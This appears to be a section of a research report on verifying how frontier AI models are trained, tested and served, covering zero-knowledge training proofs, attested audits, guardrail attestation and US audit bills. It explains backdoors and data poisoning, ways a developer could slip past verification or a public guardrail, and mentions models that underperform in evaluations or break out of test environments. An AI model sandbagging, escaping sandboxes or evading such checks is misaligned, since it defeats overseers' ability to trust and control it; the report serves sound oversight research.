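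A blueprint from June 2026 tries to make proofs about the training itself affordable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang combine logs, outside observation and proofs of a few steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that commits it to the architecture, the data set and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random records from the committed data set, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them.
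3. During the run, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device on the network cables, ideally one the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor signs the finished list of hashes, and only then reveals which steps to check.
5. The developer loads the saved weights for those steps, repeats them, and proves that the results match the hashes.

This method addresses the main weaknesses of proof of learning. The developer commits to the hashes before knowing which steps the auditor will check, and the GPUs run in a mode that gives identical results every time, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, that mode slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would cost a total of $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training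 run. They cite an earlier estimate of roughly 500,000 times for the overhead of proving training.

Nobody has built the system yet. The blueprint allows about three years for a proof of concept and lists 13 open problems. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning after the main run, and training spread over several data centres, all of which matter for the strongest models. According to the blueprint, nobody has yet demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a model with a million or more parameters. That conflicts with the figure for Kaizen, unless the claim is about the decimal arithmetic that GPUs use. Existing systems convert models to whole numbers first.

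Because the auditor checks only a sample of training steps, the blueprint catches large deviations much more reliably than small ones. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one step out of a million is false, the same 1,000 checks have a 0.1% chance of catching it. A single step could hold the roughly 250 poisoned documents that Sharif cites as enough to compromise a model.

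The starting weights are also a weak point here, because the blueprint has no finished method for checking that the initial weights a developer commits to are fresh random numbers. A developer could train in secret, declare the result as its initial weights, and then do a short, fully verified training run from them.

### What an auditor can recover afterwards

Most existing models have no such records. An auditor may still be able to repeat parts of the run if the developer kept checkpoints (saved sets of weights), the order of the data, the random seeds and the optimizer's internal state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Keeping one for each of a million steps would take 810 petabytes. Keeping every thousandth would take 810 terabytes, but the auditor might have to repeat up to a thousand steps to check a single step.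 If the repeated steps reproduce the later checkpoint exactly, those data and settings do lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the result is only close, the tolerance problem returns. Unless somebody timestamped the checkpoints' hashes during the run, the developer might have made these records later.

Ancestry tests need no records from the training run. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The tester sends many random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent and counts how often they agree. Unrelated models also agree by coincidence, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. The test therefore compares the count with the agreement expected from unrelated models. Suppose the suspect gives the same next word as its supposed parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts,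 and the same next word as the most similar unrelated model on 270. Such counts vary by about 15 by chance, so a gap of 130 is strong evidence of some connection.

Agreement between the suspect and its supposed parent is stronger evidence that they are connected than of how they are connected. The suspect may descend from the parent, the parent from the suspect, or both from a third model. A model distilled from the parent's answers would also agree with it, because distillation trains the model to imitate those answers. Dates can rule out some of these explanations. For example, a receipt for the parent from before the suspect's release makes it less likely that the parent is the copy.

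An auditor with access to both sets of weights can often tell copying from distillation by comparing them. When Fang and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small image model on the same data from different random starting points, the finished models were on average 71 units apart, while the weights had a length of about 55. Independently trained models therefore end up far apart, and two sets of weights that are close together almost certainly share an origin. A distilled model that started from its own random weights would be far from its teacher. A thief could disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the positions of the numbers but not the model's outputs, so the auditor would have to match up the units first. A measured program in a TEE could make the comparison and sign the result together with both digests, so neither company would have to show its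 weights to the other.

Recovering facts about the training data is harder. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to infer facts such as the share of female patients in a set of hand X-rays. The verifier trains many stand-in models on data with and without the required share, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their first-layer weights. The paper found that this method could have unacceptably high error rates when used alone, so it proposes retraining the model under cryptographic protection in doubtful cases, which takes a lot of computation. For a large language model, even training the stand-ins would take too much computation.

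An auditor can run a narrower test by measuring how well the model predicts one particular banned document. An unusually good score suggests that the model memorised it. The system Liang and colleagues designed could prove such a score for a closed model. But the model might also score well on a document that other websites quote widely, even if the developer never used the banned copy, and a poor score doesn't show that the document was absent from the training data.

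### Which links a rule on training requires

Rules on training need different parts of the lineage, and most also need evidence from outside the chain.

| Rule | Records it needs | Outside evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain training data | The corpus and training run of this model and every earlier model | A scan of the corpus |
| Duty to name the base model | The starting weights of each run | Ancestry tests against known models |
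| Ban on distilling a rival's model | The corpus | The rival's logs of its own answers |
| Compute threshold | The size and length of every run, back to random initial weights | Independent observation of the machines |
| International limit on training | The same, for every large data centre | Inspections to find undeclared sites |

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order used 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both relied on developers to report their own figures. Finished weights can't replace those reports. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model crosses 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens. Its weight files would be the same size whether training stopped at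 20 trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

The blueprint's records would make it fairly easy to detect a developer that understated its computation. A larger model than declared wouldn't match the committed weights. A developer that used ten times the declared data would fail nine out of ten data checks, so two checks would catch it with 99% probability. Extra steps would show up as extra network traffic.

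Whether a model exceeds a threshold on total computation also depends on its lineage. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. Each run is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it. If the second company doesn't disclose the base model, an accurate record of its own run will make the finished model look compliant. Distillation poses a similar problem, because a record of the student's training run doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher.

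Attested inference can help enforce rules about training even though it does not show how a model was trained. A regulator could keep a register of weight digests with accepted training records and require public services to issue receipts. A receipt whose digest was not in the register would expose an unregistered model. Providers would need conversion records for quantized copies, because quantization changes the digest. The check would miss models that a company uses only internally.

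Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that rival states can't rely on chips from a handful of vendors to verify international limits, and that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to arrive. Their blueprint could begin with attested network cards in existing clusters, but it requires physical devices owned by the auditor against well-resourced adversaries, so states would have to let inspectors into their data centres. They cite nuclear safeguards, which combine accounting for material with site inspections and environmental sampling, as a model. No kind of attestation would reveal a training run at an undeclared site, so a treaty would need some equivalent of the inspections and sampling to find it.

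## What attested weights say about behaviour

Many people who ask how a developer trained a model mainly want to know how the model will behave. If so, they may not need training records at all. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends only on its weights, its serving configuration, the input and chance. How the weights came about has no further influence.
2. A receipt from measured software can fix both the weights and the configuration.
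3. Tests of those weights in that configuration show how the model will behave.

If all three are true, a verifier who knows the digest h can ignore the model's history and test the model.

The premise about history is the least doubtful. If two developers arrived at exactly the same weights, one from licensed data and the other from stolen data, their models would give the same answers, apart from rounding and chance. The argument therefore covers only behaviour. A ban on certain training data concerns the history itself, so no test of behaviour can establish whether a company complied.

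The premise about configuration is harder to satisfy because the weight digest doesn't cover the system prompt, sampling settings, filters, tools or other parts of the set-up. A provider could cover these by including them in the measured software or adding a hash of them to each receipt.

Testing can show how attested weights behave on ordinary questions. Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 random questions from a hospital's records, runs them through the weights with digest h, and finds no dangerous answers. By the same arithmetic as for sampling re-run answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the model's answers to such questions are dangerous. This result applies to every attested run of the same weights in the same configuration, even at another provider, as long as the hospital keeps asking similar questions. It no longer applies if the digest changes. A training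 record couldn't replace the test, because nobody can work out a model's error rate on drug doses from a description of its training data.

### Attestable Audits

A customer who relies on someone else's test needs evidence that the tester used the weights that now answer the customer's questions. *Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a way to get this evidence when the developer won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test program and a set of questions. The rest happens in three steps, each in its own TEE:

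1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer checks the TEE's hardware report, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and uploads it. The TEE quantizes the model, returns the smaller copy in encrypted form, and publishes an attestation containing both digests.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted program and questions. The TEE runs the program in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it can't interfere with anything else, and gets a single overall score. An attestation in a public log ties this score to the digests of the model, program and questions.
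3. **Inference.** The TEE that serves customers fetches these attestations, hashes the model that the provider loads, and stops if the digest doesn't match. With each answer, the customer gets an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A customer who gets a harmful answer can take its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. (PAL\*M can attest to test scores in a similar way.)

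The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with a 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU server.

| | 4-bit copy in the TEE | 16-bit copy on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
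| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The researchers report an extra cost of 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this ratio matches their price for the same processor without a TEE ($2.61). By their prices, the run in the TEE cost nearly 50 times as much as the run on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU. They expect a factor of about 5 on GPUs that support TEEs, and the 1 to 3% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured suggests that it could be much smaller.

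The attestation shows that the program computed a score of 2.4%, or 12 toxic answers out of 500. It doesn't establish the model's true rate of toxic answers. The same 4-bit model scored 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs outside the TEE, a difference the researchers attributed to randomness in how the model chooses its words.

A more serious weakness of the preparation step is that the developer audits the quantized copy but deploys the full model, assuming that the audit is a good enough approximation. The table gives reason for caution about this assumption, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A dishonest developer could also train a model whose bad behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded, so that the harmless copy passes the audit and customers get the harmful original. It is safer to audit exactly the weights that customers will use.

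Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware. The researchers assume that encrypted memory stops physical attackers, an assumption that TEE.fail has since disproved for Intel and AMD servers. They suggest running the audit on several makes of TEE so that each party can choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any of them could then leak the weights or the questions.

### Behaviour that tests miss

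The calculation with 3,000 questions assumes that future questions will resemble the ones in the test. This fails if somebody has planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion, a million random test prompts have about a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every message. A model with a backdoor therefore passes the test almost as often as a clean one. A regulator who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the test should still think it is about 1% after the model passes.

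An outsider can plant a backdoor by getting documents into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data. The same pattern held during fine-tuning. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the corpus. The strongest models today are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to them, but it gives no reason to expect that a larger corpus would protect them.

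A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor more thoroughly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. It could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such models:

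- **Testers who can only send inputs.** If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that testers cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Even people who have seen some triggered inputs can't make new ones.
- **Testers who have the weights and the training data.** For two simple kinds of model, a trainer can add a backdoor that even these testers can't feasibly detect. One kind uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about random graphs are too hard to solve in practice.

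The first result assumes secure signatures, which receipts also depend on, so anyone who relies on receipts already accepts that assumption. It applies to most customers of closed models, who can only send prompts. The second result is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods, and it does not prove that an auditor who holds a language model's weights can never find a backdoor.

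*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that outsiders who plant backdoors through training data alone can't protect them cryptographically. Because the model learns the rule for recognising a trigger from labelled examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training procedure and reconstruct the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The proof doesn't cover triggers that a trainer writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training.

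An auditor who has never seen the trigger has no examples to work from, so Kaneko's result is most useful after an incident. If the provider kept its requests and receipts, an auditor could collect the inputs that set off the bad behaviour, reconstruct the rule, and search for earlier requests that used the same trigger on the same weights.

Models can also behave differently in tests even if nobody planted a trigger. *Attestable Audits* cites research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Even when the weights and configuration are identical in testing and deployment, a model may still detect a test from its questions.

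### Would training records settle the matter?

Training records would help detect backdoors that tests miss, but only to a limited extent, because even a perfect record of the corpus doesn't reveal which documents are poisoned.

In the second kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A record of the data, code and settings would still be accurate. Adding the random numbers to the record wouldn't expose the backdoor, because nobody can feasibly tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones.

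The risk of a hidden backdoor depends on who chose the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or that several independent servers could generate them together. All three have to happen before or during training, and they suit only a customer who specifies the whole procedure and pays someone else to run it. If the trainer also designs the procedure, as is normal for a commercial language model, Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder. Further training by the customer may not help, since they proved that backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

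Honest training on clean data can also produce a model that behaves badly. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), US Representative Sara Jacobs complains that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A September coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), refers to loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Both present these incidents as failures by the companies to control their models, not as sabotage. A complete training record would show how the developers made such models, but nobody knows how to predict this kind of behaviour from it.

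Training records can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose the regulator's 1% suspicion is split evenly between poisoned documents from outsiders and a dishonest trainer. A record that reliably excluded poisoned documents would lower the total to about 0.5%. Testing the attested weights is still far more informative about a model's everyday error rate than any record of how they were made.

### Attesting a guardrail

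Because tests can't cover every input, many developers add a guardrail, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Customers normally can't tell whether the guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show that it is running.

The system is for AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own. The guardrail is open source, but the developer's agent stays private. A small program containing the guardrail starts in a TEE, loads the agent and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Each response comes with a hardware report that covers the program, the request and the response, and users can check the report against the public source code.

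The prototype, which ran on Nitro Enclaves, made responses 34% slower on average. Renting a server large enough for the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent. To simulate tampering, Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change.

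The guardrail was much less reliable. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, to screen content. It flagged only 54% of the unsafe messages, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Together these rates give an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Of the messages it judged safe, 13% were unsafe. A valid proof therefore shows that a response went through a filter that missed nearly half of the unsafe messages in this test.

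Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent whose answers get past it. For example, an agent that reports financial news could give users false advice and attach a valid proof to every message. The prototype also called Llama Guard through an outside service, so its attestation covered the call but not the model that replied.

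### Audits and approval before release

In the United States, some outside checks on AI models now have deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in early December under the White House's AI accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

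The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The announced dates don't cover how auditors will confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

In its published letter, ARI argues that audits should be mandatory as well as independent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who does the testing and what a developer needs before release.

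| Proposal | Who tests the models | Conditions for release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | Introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with power to block release | Discussion draft; most measures would start only after 18 months |

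All these arrangements depend on the released model being the one that was tested. A partial chain can provide evidence of this without any training records. The regulator could keep a register of digests, as for rules on training, but add a digest only after an auditor had tested those exact weights in the configuration the company plans to deploy. Receipts would then show whether the service runs a registered model, and re-running a random sample of answers would guard against forged hardware evidence.

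Suppose an audit leaves a 2% chance that the tested model has a dangerous flaw. The regulator also sees a 10% chance that the company serves a different, untested model, which would have a 30% chance of such a flaw. The overall chance that customers face a flawed model is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If receipts and re-runs reduce the chance of substitution to 0.3%, as in the hospital's case, the total falls to about 2.1%. Reducing it below 2% would take better tests rather than more evidence about which model is running.

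Updates complicate the scheme. The version of the FRONTIER Act summarized in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), which the sponsor has since revised, required developers to publish information when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" model. Comparing digests can't determine what counts as substantial, since a new file format changes the digest and a new system prompt doesn't. A regulator would need a rule for deciding which changes to the weights or the configuration require a new test.

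The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. No customers collect receipts from internal use, so the government's evaluators would have to get them from the company, which could leave out the runs of an untested model. Their presence inside the company could help them detect missing receipts, if they can inspect the servers and compare the number of receipts with the amount of computing the machines have done.
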